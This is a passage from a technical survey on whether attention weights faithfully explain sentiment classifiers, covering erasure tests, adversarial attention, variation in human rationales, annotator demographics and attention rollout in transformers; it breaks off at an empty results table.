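"Overpriced" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, because deleting one "awful" leaves the other to support the negative label. The first "awful" is much better by sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two measures can rank explanations in opposite orders. In their view, this does not mean that either measure is mistaken, because asking for a faithful explanation leaves open what the explanation claims about the model. Researchers have to choose that claim and justify their choice by the explanation's purpose. Sufficiency is suited to finding which words would be enough to get a review labeled negative, and comprehensiveness to finding which words to change.

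*Learning to Explain*, which prefers agreement with human rationales, also objects that erasure tests are circular because nobody has the true explanation to check them against. But human rationales don't supply the true explanation either. Agreement is a more stable measure, but it only measures how closely attention matches those rationales. An erasure test measures the model itself, though imperfectly. In the "but" classifier, even a crude deletion test reveals an error despite perfect agreement with human rationales.

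### Do other weights give the same prediction?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention without using human rationales. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should roughly match other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should change the prediction. Their main model was a bidirectional recurrent network with additive attention. Their sentiment datasets were SST, the film review sentences from which SST-2 derives, averaging 19 words each, and IMDB, film reviews averaging 179 words.

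They compared attention with gradients and with a leave-one-out measure, which deletes one word at a time and records how much the prediction changes. For each text they computed Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of words:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

The averages below are ranges where texts with positive and negative predictions differed:

| Attention compared with | SST | IMDB |
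|---|---|---|
| Gradients, recurrent network | 0.38–0.40 | 0.37 |
| Leave-one-out, recurrent network | 0.33–0.34 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Gradients, network without context | 0.69 | 0.65–0.66 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients put about 68 percent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. For the network in the last row, which processes each word separately, the figure is about 83 percent on IMDB. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent layer causes the difference, because it lets every word influence every hidden state. If so, a map of the attention weights on individual words can be misleading.

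One objection is that long texts contain many unimportant words, whose ranking by importance is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that the same noise affected gradients and leave-one-out, which generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. Chaszczewicz describes a later objection that is harder to answer. Agreement with another method is a fair test only if that method is close to the truth, and later work found little correlation among a range of such methods.

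In the next experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times. They recorded the median change in the prediction, which for two labels is the change in the probability of a positive label. In many texts from every dataset, this change was small even when one word had received much of the attention. One negative film review included "what a waste of time", and the model's attention fell mainly on "waste". The probability of a positive label was 0.01, and shuffling the weights typically changed it by only 0.006.

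Jain and Wallace then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no words in common. They often found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to this maximum. In the film review, the adversarial weights emphasized "was" instead of "waste", and the probability stayed at 0.01. They argue that the two words cannot both be mainly responsible for the label, so a map that highlights "waste" should not be presented as the reason for the label.

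The arithmetic of attention shows when this can happen. If α′ is the new attention vector, the input to the final softmax changes by

(α′₁ − α₁)Uh₁ + … + (α′ₙ − αₙ)Uhₙ

The differences between old and new weights always add up to zero. If Uhᵢ is the same at every word, as in the "but" classifier, the expression is zero and any weights give the same prediction. If Uhᵢ is nearly the same at every word, large shifts in attention have small effects. There were exceptions outside sentiment. In hospital notes that indicated diabetes, a few words seem to have provided most of the evidence, and changing the weights changed the prediction.

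### Removing the weights in order of size

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tests whether attention weights identify the hidden states that matter to the final layer, which is easier than identifying important words. Serrano and Smith set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and ran the final layer again. This leaves the text intact, so the recurrent network never receives a broken sentence.

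Serrano and Smith trained models to predict ratings on Yelp and Amazon (five possible labels) and IMDB (ten). Most of their detailed results come from the hierarchical model of Yang and colleagues, where they set the attention weights on whole sentences to zero. Zeroing the highest weight usually changed the output probabilities more than zeroing a random one. But in 84.2 percent of IMDB reviews, 87.1 percent of Amazon reviews and 87.7 percent of Yelp reviews, neither change altered the predicted rating. This is partly because reviewers repeat their opinions, so the remaining sentences can still support the same rating.

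Serrano and Smith therefore kept removing weights, from the largest down, until the label changed. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) describes the version of this test that deletes words. The score is the smallest share of top-ranked words whose removal changes the label, or 1 if the label never changes. A good explanation should need few removals. Serrano and Smith compared attention's order with a random order and an order based on gradients, which measured how sensitive the decision was to each weight.

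Removing words in order of attention often changed the label sooner than removing them in random order, but clearly did worse than removing them in order of gradient. In every model with a recurrent or convolutional layer, including some that sort questions by topic, the gradient order changed the label sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In recurrent models that weighted all the words of a review at once, the researchers often had to remove a large share of the words, including many with tiny weights, before the label changed, even though a shift to a neighboring rating among the five or ten possible would have been enough.

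When Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent layer below attention with a convolutional one, which gives each word access to only two neighbors on each side, labels changed after far fewer removals. When they dropped the layer entirely, even fewer were necessary, and attention was generally at least as good a guide as gradients. This fits the correlations in Jain and Wallace, and suggests that recurrent networks spread the evidence from a few words over many hidden states. The "but" classifier is an extreme case of the same effect. The bidirectional layer, which Sen and colleagues credit with making attention more human-like, may therefore also make the weights a less reliable record of which words the model used.

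### The reply: an explanation, but not the only one

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but dispute what the adversarial weights prove. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for every text, without regard to the part of the network that computes them, so no trained model had produced those weights. With 179 hidden states to combine into a single probability, many combinations unsurprisingly give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also reject the assumption that a prediction can have only one explanation. The model could still have used "waste" even if "was" could have produced the same output.

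Wiegreffe and Pinter began by checking whether the models needed attention. Fixing all the attention weights at equal values reduced classification F1 from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB and from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST. The loss on two news datasets was so small that they dropped them, since a network that doesn't need attention cannot be used to test whether attention explains its decisions. They kept SST as a borderline case.

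They also trained the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much attention varies by chance. It varied a great deal for some medical predictions, which makes the adversarial weights there less impressive. On SST it was fairly stable, so chance variation cannot explain the large differences that Jain and Wallace found.

Their most informative experiment trained a whole network to be an adversary. It had to imitate the predictions of the original model across the dataset while keeping its attention as different as possible:

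loss = difference in predictions − λ · KL divergence between attention vectors

A larger λ gives more weight to making the attention differ from the original. On IMDB, one such network reached a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.615 from the original attention, with a classification F1 of 0.905. When the network was not trained to differ, the divergence was only 0.043. On SST, a network with a divergence of 0.623 had an F1 of 0.815. Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasize that adversarial attention is harder to obtain this way than by adjusting the attention for each text separately, and their results show that the earlier method exaggerated the effect. But they also show that complete, accurate sentiment classifiers can have very different attention, which supports much of Jain and Wallace's original point.

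Wiegreffe and Pinter then asked whether the adversary's weights were as useful as the original ones. They built a simple classifier that processes every word on its own, imposed a fixed set of attention weights on it, and trained the rest:

| Weights imposed on the simple classifier | Classification F1, SST | Classification F1, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.817 | 0.888 |
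| Weights from the original recurrent network | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the adversary | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights were the best guide, and the adversary's weights were much worse than equal weights. Ordinary attention evidently finds words that are informative about sentiment well enough to help a different model.

That is good evidence against the idea that attention weights are arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. The simple classifier shows which words carry information about the label, not which words the recurrent network used. The "but" classifier ignores words such as "slow", yet it would also pass this test if those words predict the label well. The test seems to explain why attention often looks plausible, since people also choose words that indicate sentiment.

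Jacovi and Goldberg trace part of the dispute to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace assume that a model reasons similarly whenever its inputs and decisions are similar, so one text with one prediction should not have several unrelated explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Under that assumption, their own adversarial models are a counterexample to attention's faithfulness, because they make nearly the same predictions with different attention weights. But the assumption is doubtful, since a model that counts complaints and one that looks for "but" could agree on thousands of reviews.

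In general, researchers can train attention to look unrelated to what a model actually uses.

### Later tests

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, produced some of the best evidence for attention as an explanation. They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing a hidden state reduces uncertainty about the model's output. For each dataset, they grouped hidden states by their attention rank within each text, with the top-ranked states together, the second-ranked together, and so on. They then checked whether the higher-ranked groups were more informative.

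Wen and colleagues found that, for bidirectional recurrent networks with additive attention, the rank correlation between attention weights and the information in the hidden states averaged 0.92 across all their datasets, which included SST and IMDB. When they fixed the attention weights and trained only the rest of the network, the correlation fell by 0.71 on SST and 0.16 on IMDB. The attention mechanism had therefore learned to favor informative hidden states. Averaged over several types of network, the correlation was 0.80 for additive attention and 0.45 for dot-product attention, the kind used in transformers.

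Because the measure combines many texts, a high correlation does not guarantee that the weights are accurate for any one review. Wen and colleagues also state that the measure connects the output to hidden states, not to the original words. In their adversarially trained networks, the correlation fell by only 0.04 on SST and 0.08 on IMDB, which they take as a sign that attention is robust. But these networks emphasized different words from the originals while making similar predictions. If attention favors informative hidden states in both cases, the information must be available at different words in different networks, and a high weight on "was" may reflect evidence from "waste".

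By 2026, researchers commonly accepted that plausibility and faithfulness are distinct, and treated attention as something to verify. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), which studies hate speech, states that the two properties are not interchangeable and that its agreement scores measure only plausibility. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) applies the comprehensiveness and sufficiency metrics to large language models on sentiment and other tasks. It uses LIME and a similar method, partly because these tend to be more comprehensive than attention.

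Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, take a middle position. They treat attention maps as a source of hypotheses, which researchers should test by switching off individual heads and measuring the effect. They warn that redundancy can make this test misleading. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant, even though removing both would do serious damage. Deleting words has the same problem, as in the example of the repeated "awful".

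### What each side concedes

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Jain and Wallace concede that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth about a model, that the attention mechanism may hardly ever produce their adversarial weights, and that a prediction may have several valid explanations. They limit their firmest conclusions to recurrent networks. Serrano and Smith accept that attention gives some indication of importance, though a noisy one.

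Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that adversarial attention exists and warn against treating attention as the one true account of how inputs lead to outputs. They argue that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether people want a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Sen and colleagues, who defend attention as a human-like explanation, concede that it is not faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg concede that any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined researcher can always find a case where it fails. They therefore want faithfulness judged by degree rather than as a yes-or-no verdict, and suggest that a method might be faithful enough for film review sentiment but not for answering questions. On present evidence, attention in a recurrent sentiment classifier seems better than random, usually worse than the alternatives, and more reliable the less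 the network mixes information from different words.

Agreement with human rationales is still useful within these limits because it can flag odd words worth testing. If a sentiment classifier often puts high weights on "was" or on a restaurant's name, its agreement score will fall, and someone can look at the reviews responsible. They can then change the suspicious word while keeping the sentence natural. Rewriting the example as "The food is great but the service is painfully slow" would reduce the "was" classifier's confidence in a negative label from 0.97 to 0.5, confirming that it relies on the tense. If the confidence hardly moved, the weight on "was" might only show where a recurrent network stored evidence from other words.

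A high agreement score does not give comparable reassurance, because it would not reveal the "but" classifier's shortcut. Ruling out such a shortcut requires testing words that the annotator did not mark and that received little attention from the model.

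## The case that there is no single human rationale

The comparisons so far treat a person's highlights as a fixed target. But people who agree completely about a review's label often highlight different words. Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, had 332 people label the same ten film reviews and mark the words that supported their labels. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of annotators:

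α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means unanimous agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. For the labels, alpha was 1 on six of the reviews and at least 0.8 on the other four. For the highlights, it averaged only 0.28 to 0.35 under every set of instructions that asked people to mark words and phrases supporting their chosen label and let them do so by dragging across the text.

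People differed greatly even in how much text they highlighted. In one group given identical instructions, a quarter of the participants highlighted less than 8.8 percent of the words, and another quarter highlighted more than 18.2 percent.

### Why people mark different words

Sen and colleagues noticed several differences in how annotators highlighted restaurant reviews. Some mark keywords, while others mark the whole sentence that expresses an opinion. When a glowing review contains one complaint, some mark both the praise and the complaint, while others mark only the praise. People also interpret some phrases differently, such as "I come here often", which one reader takes as praise and another as a neutral fact. In mixed reviews, such differences can change the label as well as the highlights.

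People disagree in the same way about indirect opinions. One film review in Sullivan and colleagues' study ends by joking that the film would be worth watching only if every other film on earth had been destroyed. Most participants left this sentence unmarked, and a few marked nearly all of it. In the same review, at least 17 of the 18 people in each condition marked "worst" as a reason for the negative label.

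The usual task also leaves out evidence against the chosen label, even though people notice it. When Sullivan and colleagues asked for this evidence as well, the typical participant marked 3.5 to 4.8 percent of the words as counting against the label, compared with 10.3 to 12.9 percent in favor. In two of the three groups with this task, more than 70 percent of participants used the same word on both sides at least once. For example, "not very interesting" counts against a film, but "interesting" alone could count for it. A rationale that marks each word only as one or zero cannot record that a word's role depends on the words around it.

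### Carelessness, style and judgment

Some of this variation is carelessness. For *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and warned them that they would reject any submission with no highlighted words. On a set of commonsense questions, about 17 percent of submissions from workers with approval rates above 80 percent were still empty, compared with about 1.7 percent from workers above 95 percent. At every approval level, some workers marked only the first word of a text, or mostly punctuation and words such as "the". Amazon's top qualification did not exclude such workers either, so Chiang and Lee chose reliable ones by hand after a trial of ten tasks.

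Other differences are matters of style, where two people have the same reason but draw its boundaries differently. In "The food was great but the service was painfully slow", suppose one annotator marks only "painfully slow". The table compares this rationale with two others:

| Second annotator's highlights | Why they differ | Token F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the service was painfully slow" | Whole clause instead of keywords | 0.57 | 0.40 |
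| "great", "painfully", "slow" | Evidence for both sides | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The second annotator in the top row is responding to the same complaint, while the one in the bottom row has a different idea of what counts as a reason. Yet both measures show much lower agreement in the top row, where the difference is one of style. A kappa of 0.40 is close to the agreement between two people on short Yelp reviews, so low scores between annotators do not by themselves prove that they judge reviews differently.

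Researchers can isolate highlighting style by giving annotators the reason and asking only for the highlights. *LiTEx* (2025) does this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Two annotators received 201 sentence pairs with a label and a written explanation, and marked the words that supported the explanation. Their selections had an average IOU of 0.889 with each other, but only 0.659 and 0.712 with the dataset's original highlights. People can therefore highlight very consistently once they know the reason, although they still have different habits about which words to mark.

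Research on the same task shows that people's reasons also differ. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted people's written explanations into eight types, such as reliance on word meaning, on missing information or on knowledge of the world. They measured how much the types chosen by four annotators overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. When all four chose the same label, the overlap was 0.76 in one dataset and 0.62 in the other. When they chose three different labels, it was 0.50 and 0.54. In the second dataset, annotators who agreed on the label were only slightly more likely to have the same kind of reason.

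Individuals also had consistent preferences. One annotator used inferences from world knowledge in 54 percent of explanations and another in 16 percent, on largely the same items. Random carelessness would not produce such differences. They could still reflect how people explain their judgments rather than how they make them, since a person may notice two good reasons and write down the more familiar kind.

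Even one person can reach the same verdict for different reasons. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compares judgments of a sentence against a text with judgments of it against a picture. One annotator rejected the same sentence both times, for the text because a girl was playing rather than learning a new program, and for the picture because the girl's parents were absent. The reverse, the same reason with different labels, occurred in 14 of 850 pairs of explanations.

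These results come from a different task and from written explanations rather than highlights. For sentiment, the best evidence that people really judge differently is still how they handle indirect remarks and mixed opinions.

### How the question shapes the highlights

The wording of the task can change highlights even when the annotators are reliable. Chiang and Lee gave their selected workers 100 sentences from SST-2 with the correct sentiment, and collected three rationales per sentence under each of seven instructions. Four were vague requests for words or parts that "support" the sentiment or are "critical for predicting" it. Two added examples to one of these, with either single words or long phrases marked. The last told workers to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident about the sentiment.

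They also compared the highlights with several explanation methods applied to BERT. The table shows kappa for gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. Integrated gradients add up the gradients as the input changes from a blank to the real text, and occlusion hides one word at a time.

| Instruction | Words highlighted | Gradients | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal test | 21% | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
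| Words, "critical" | 29% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Parts, "support" | 32% | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Words, "support" | 36% | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Examples with single words | 36% | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Parts, "critical" | 38% | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Examples with long phrases | 45% | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Integrated gradients match human rationales best under the removal test, but they do much worse than ordinary gradients when annotators have seen long phrases marked. A researcher could therefore reverse the ranking of two methods by rewording the task. The scores for integrated gradients and occlusion drop almost steadily as annotators highlight more words, so the instructions may matter mainly because they change how many words people highlight. Each score is the best match with any of the three annotators, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

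The removal test also produced the highest agreement between annotators, while examples did not help. This advantage did not carry over to the commonsense questions, where most of the patterns from SST-2 disappeared. The test is also not a neutral definition of a reason, because it can miss repeated evidence, as erasure tests on models can. If a review says "awful" twice, an annotator who applies the test literally might mark neither.

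Sullivan and colleagues seem to contradict these results, because their six sets of instructions had little effect on the words people chose. But they did not include a removal test, and Chiang and Lee also found no clear pattern among their vague wordings. The interface mattered more in the film reviews. When people could drag the cursor across several words, the typical participant marked 14.2 percent of the text. When they had to click each word, this fell to 5.7 percent, and to 4.5 percent if the instructions also asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases". Half of the participants who could drag marked the whole of "worst movie I have seen", compared with 3 of 18 and 1 of 18 in the other two groups.

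Much of what looks like a human preference for phrases may therefore reflect what is easiest to select with a mouse. If annotators could drag to select text in one dataset but not in another, the same attention vector could get quite different scores on the two.

### Do groups of people highlight differently?

If real differences in judgment exist, they might follow people's backgrounds. Jakobsen and colleagues tested this with SST-2 and DynaSent, a collection of sentences from reviews of products and services. They recruited Black, Latino and white annotators in two age groups, under 36 and over 37, and collected one annotation per sentence from each of the six groups. The annotators chose the labels themselves, because people may struggle to explain a label that someone else has chosen, and then marked all the words they considered evidence for their choice.

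Each person annotated about ten sentences. After excluding people whose survey answers did not match the age or ethnicity they were recruited for, Jakobsen and colleagues had 26 annotators per group for SST-2 and 48 for DynaSent. Many of those excluded had been recruited as Latino but described themselves as white, which shows how rough these categories are.

To separate differences in reasons from differences in labels, the researchers compared rationales only for sentences that all six groups had given the same label, 152 from SST-2 and 209 from DynaSent. White annotators' rationales were on average more similar to those of other groups, and young Black annotators' were the least similar, especially on the two sentiment datasets.

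Jakobsen and colleagues then trained 16 transformers on each dataset and extracted word scores in two ways. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers into one weight per input word. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the model's output backward through the network to the input words. They calculated token F1 for each group, with k based on that group's average rationale length.

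With relevance propagation, the models agreed more with older annotators than with younger ones in every ethnic group on both datasets, except on SST-2, where they agreed more with younger white annotators than with older white ones. Attention rollout gave similar results, but they varied more between models. Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that models generally align best with older and white annotators. They suggest that the exception arises partly because SST-2 consists of informal film reviews from a website popular with younger people.

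The lengths of the rationales offer a simpler explanation. These are the average shares of words that each group highlighted:

| | SST-2, under 36 | SST-2, over 37 | DynaSent, under 36 | DynaSent, over 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black annotators | 25.1% | 32.1% | 32.5% | 33.7% |
| Latino annotators | 27.8% | 30.7% | 29.8% | 31.5% |
| White annotators | 32.7% | 29.1% | 29.1% | 34.7% |

Older annotators highlighted more words than younger ones in every comparison except the one between white annotators on SST-2, which is also the only comparison where the models did not score higher with the older group. Guessing also gets a higher token F1 when people highlight more words. On SST-2, it would score about 0.25 against young Black annotators and 0.33 against young white ones, a larger gap than the average difference of 0.054 between the models' scores for the best- and worst-matched groups.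 A measure that corrects for chance, such as kappa, might remove the age pattern.

Rationale length does not fully explain the differences between groups, because young Black annotators highlighted a typical share of the words on DynaSent and their rationales still resembled those of other groups less. But each sentence had only one annotation per group, so a difference between two groups on any sentence is a difference between two people. In Sullivan and colleagues, the amount that individuals highlighted varied by roughly half the average. If the same holds here, the average share for 26 people would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and many of the gaps in the table could be due to chance.

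Research on labels gives another reason not to treat demographic groups as the main source of disagreement. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies in which race helped predict people's judgments of hate speech but gender and education did not. How people used social media, and whether they considered toxic comments a problem, were also very informative. An annotator's habits in reading film reviews could matter more for sentiment than age does, though Jakobsen and colleagues did not test this.

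### Larger models and lower agreement

Agreement with human rationales mostly fell as models grew, although Jakobsen and colleagues had expected it to rise because larger models generally classified the texts better. With attention rollout, the negative correlation between model size and token F1 was significant on both sentiment datasets. With relevance propagation, the correlation was significantly negative only on DynaSent, and it was significantly positive on the commonsense questions. The gap between the best- and worst-matched groups was unrelated to model size.

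Distilled models, small models trained to imitate larger ones, did fairly well. DistilRoBERTa had an average F1 of 0.36 with relevance propagation, compared with an average of 0.29 across all 16 models. Models that matched a group's labels well did not necessarily match its rationales well.

The trend is less certain than the significance tests suggest. The researchers combined the six groups' scores in each test, so the 96 data points came from 16 models, and the six from each model are closely related. The models also differ in design and training as well as size, and most of the scores are close to chance. The decline is good evidence against the idea that better classifiers automatically become more human-like, but it doesn't establish that size is the cause.

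### Highlights are not a record of reading

Another complication is that people highlight words to justify a label they have already chosen. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compares these highlights with eye-tracking recordings of people reading, which already existed for the SST-2 sentences in Jakobsen and colleagues.

Eberle and colleagues merged the highlights for each sentence by majority vote. They then selected equally many words by gaze, and again by the relevance scores of RoBERTa-base, a medium-sized transformer. These are the kappas between the selections on SST-2:

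| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Highlights and eye movements | 0.31 |
| Eye movements and model | 0.26 |
| Highlights and model | 0.46 |

The model's word scores agreed with people's highlights more closely than people's eye movements did. On DynaSent, which has no eye-tracking data, the kappa between highlights and model was 0.41. A model can therefore match how people justify a label better than it matches how they read the text. This supports Riedl's comparison of machine explanations to the explanations people give after the fact. It also weakens any inference that a model thinks like people because it matches their highlights.

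The low scores for eye movements may have other causes. Gaze reflects reading in general as well as the decision about sentiment, as in the study by Zhao and colleagues. The highlights and the eye-movement recordings also come from different people.

The kappa of 0.46 is hard to reconcile with the results in Jakobsen and colleagues. When two selections have the same size and cover a share s of the words,

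κ = (F1 − s) / (1 − s)

so with about 30 percent of the words highlighted, even DistilRoBERTa's F1 of 0.36 corresponds to a kappa of only 0.09. Eberle and colleagues used the same highlights and a similar method. Merging six people's rationales removes some noise, but this might raise the score by half, not multiply it by five. Chiang and Lee also found kappas well above chance on SST-2, although they counted only the best-matching annotator.

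Some technical choice, perhaps in training or in converting word-piece scores into word scores, probably explains much of the gap. If so, that choice affects measured agreement far more than the choice of demographic group does, and the small differences between groups need replication before anyone relies on them.

### Shared words still carry a signal

Defenders of human rationales can reply that disagreement about some words does not make the whole rationale arbitrary. In the short negative review from Sullivan and colleagues, nearly everyone marked "worst" and "bad", whatever the instructions or interface. Chiang and Lee found that the few words people marked under the removal test tended to be among those marked under the other instructions. These results suggest that people agree on a core of decisive words but differ in how much context they add.

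Sullivan and colleagues counted how many people marked each word under each of six sets of instructions and correlated these counts between conditions. The correlations rose with group size, from 0.56 to 0.65 for three randomly chosen people per condition to 0.91 to 0.95 for all 18.

These figures are about what one would expect if each person's highlights combined a shared tendency with independent variation. If r is the correlation between two individuals, the correlation between the averages of two groups of k people is

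rₖ = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

If the correlation r between two annotators is 1/3, close to the alphas for individual highlights, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of k annotators' averaged highlights as k / (k + 2). That is 0.60 for three people and 0.90 for 18. There is thus a stable collective pattern, but the three annotators in Yelp-HAT are too few to measure it well.

Individual differences can be systematic even when the average is stable. If half of a population always marks keywords and the other half always marks whole clauses, large samples will produce the same average every time, but no one's highlights will match it. The core is also smaller for some texts. Agreement on the film reviews tended to be highest for short reviews and lowest for long or ambiguous ones, where opinions are less explicit.

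For an attention-based classifier, ignoring "worst" is a more important error than ignoring "movie" in "worst movie", because nearly every reader considers "worst" a reason for the label and marking "movie" as well is only a habit of some annotators.

### Which target should attention match?

Researchers with several rationales per review have to decide whether to merge them. A majority vote removes many careless marks and is useful for checking whether attention finds the words most people consider decisive, but it can also discard good reasons. Suppose three people read "Cold soup, rude waiter, dirty tables" and each marks a different complaint. Each rationale justifies a negative label, yet the majority rationale is empty. If each person marks two complaints and each omits a different one, the majority rationale contains the whole review, which nobody marked in full.

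Fleisig and colleagues object more broadly that majority votes systematically discard less popular opinions, and that an unusual answer may come from someone who knows more about the subject. They argue that people who collect labels often confuse statistical bias, meaning distance from the average, with prejudice. They concede that keeping every answer makes it harder to remove spam. The remedies they review include control items with obvious answers and checks on completion time, which can identify careless annotators without penalizing everyone who disagrees.

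Graded targets, such as the mean rationale, preserve more information. Muscato and colleagues favor them for hate speech in *Disagreeing Rationales*. They treat variation as a reflection of different perspectives, but acknowledge that some of it comes from errors and unreliable annotators. A graded value cannot distinguish these cases. If one annotator in three marks "often" in "I come here often", the word gets a value of 1/3 whether that annotator had a sensible reading or misclicked. With three annotators, the scale also has only four levels.

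How annotators' rationales are combined also affects training. In *Human Rationale Aggregation for Balancing Performance and Explainability in Text Classification*, Tsukamoto and Li report single runs on hate speech. Training on averaged rationales produced the most accurate classifier, but training on their union produced the closest match with human highlights on two of three measures.

Keeping each annotator's rationale separate avoids mixing different people's reasons. Two recent papers on natural language inference go further and model individual annotators. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) generates explanations that fit a particular annotator's labels and reasons, and *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) treats a person's way of explaining as behavior that a model can learn. Both need many annotations from the same people. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* notes that few datasets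 record both disagreement and separate reasons. Ten sentences per person, as in Jakobsen and colleagues, are hardly enough to tell a lasting habit from chance.

Keeping each annotator's rationale separate does not settle how to score a model that matches one person well and the others badly. In the restaurant review with three complaints, attention that falls entirely on "rude waiter" matches one annotator perfectly and the other two not at all. The average score is low, even though the attention falls on a good reason. Chiang and Lee instead use the best match, which gives full credit. This is appropriate if an explanation needs to provide only one acceptable reason. However, the best-match score rises with the number of annotators even for random selections, so it needs a random baseline with the same number of annotators.

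For Yelp-HAT and similar datasets, the safest main score is probably attention's average agreement with each annotator, reported alongside its agreement with the closest one. A large gap between the two scores would help distinguish reviews where attention matches one annotator's rationale from those where it matches none. Graded targets, which weight each word by the share of annotators who marked it, become more attractive with ten or more annotators per review, because that share is then reasonably stable.

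## Agreement in transformers and large language models

The closest match between attention and human highlighting so far came from a small bidirectional recurrent network. On 50-word restaurant reviews, its average AUC was about 0.69 against individual annotators, compared with 0.74 between two people. That network produced one attention vector per review, whereas a transformer produces dozens or hundreds of attention matrices. Researchers have to reduce these to a single vector before comparing them with human highlighting, and the agreement they find depends heavily on how they do it.

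### From many matrices to one vector

BERT adds a classification token, which represents no word, to the start of every text to collect information for the label. After the last layer, the classifier uses only this token's vector. The token's row in a last-layer attention matrix is therefore the closest equivalent of a recurrent classifier's attention vector, because it contains the token's attention weights over every position in the text.

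The standard version of BERT has 12 heads per layer, so each layer has 12 such rows. The simplest approach is to average them, but this can hide a head whose weights resemble a human rationale. Suppose one head gives "slow" a weight of 0.90, while the other 11 each give it 0.02 and give the final period 0.80. On average, "slow" gets 0.09 and the period gets at least 0.73.

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) call this averaging naive and describe two improvements. One uses gradients to give more weight to the heads that affect the prediction most. The other follows attention through all the layers instead of using only the last.

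Large language models such as Llama usually have no classification token. They generate the label as the next word after the prompt, so researchers measure the attention from the position that produces this word to each word of the review.

### Attention rollout

By the last layer, the vector at "painfully" may contain mostly information from "slow", in which case a high attention weight on "painfully" is partly a weight on "slow". Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* to trace the weights back to the input words.

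Rollout first averages the heads of each layer into one matrix W. It then allows for residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output so that every position keeps some of what it already had. Rollout assumes that this share is one half:

A = ½W + ½I

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every position unchanged. Finally, rollout multiplies the matrices of all L layers:

R = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

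The attention vector is the classification token's row of R. Each entry is the sum of the weights of all routes by which information could have traveled from a word to the classification token, where a route's weight is the product of the weights along it.

Take the two-word text "painfully slow" and a transformer with two layers. In the second layer, the classification token gives 0.60 of its attention to "painfully" and 0.20 to "slow", so raw attention makes "painfully" three times as important. The rows of A that matter are:

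| | Classification token | "painfully" | "slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, classification token | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Layer 1, "painfully" | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Layer 1, "slow" | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Layer 2, classification token | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The rollout weight of "slow" is

0.60 · 0.10 + 0.30 · 0.40 + 0.10 · 0.90 = 0.27

and the same sum for "painfully" gives 0.25. "Slow" is now slightly ahead, because the vector at "painfully" had already absorbed much of it in the first layer.

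Rollout is only an approximation, because it ignores the other computations in each layer and the assumption of one half is a convention. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which studies transformers that predict numbers rather than labels, therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention could pass information along, not of how the hidden states actually change.

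Multiplying many of these matrices also makes the rows of the product, R, more alike. If all the tokens in a layer had the same attention weights, the differences between the rows would halve with every layer, and after 12 layers only 1/4,096 of the classification token's row would be specific to that token. Real attention varies more than this, but in a deep network rollout may mostly show which tokens receive attention in general.

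Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout with gradients and with the effect of blanking out one word at a time. They also tested attention flow, a variant in which a route is only as strong as its weakest link. These are the average rank correlations in the last layer:

| | Verb task, blanked words | Verb task, gradients | SST-2, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
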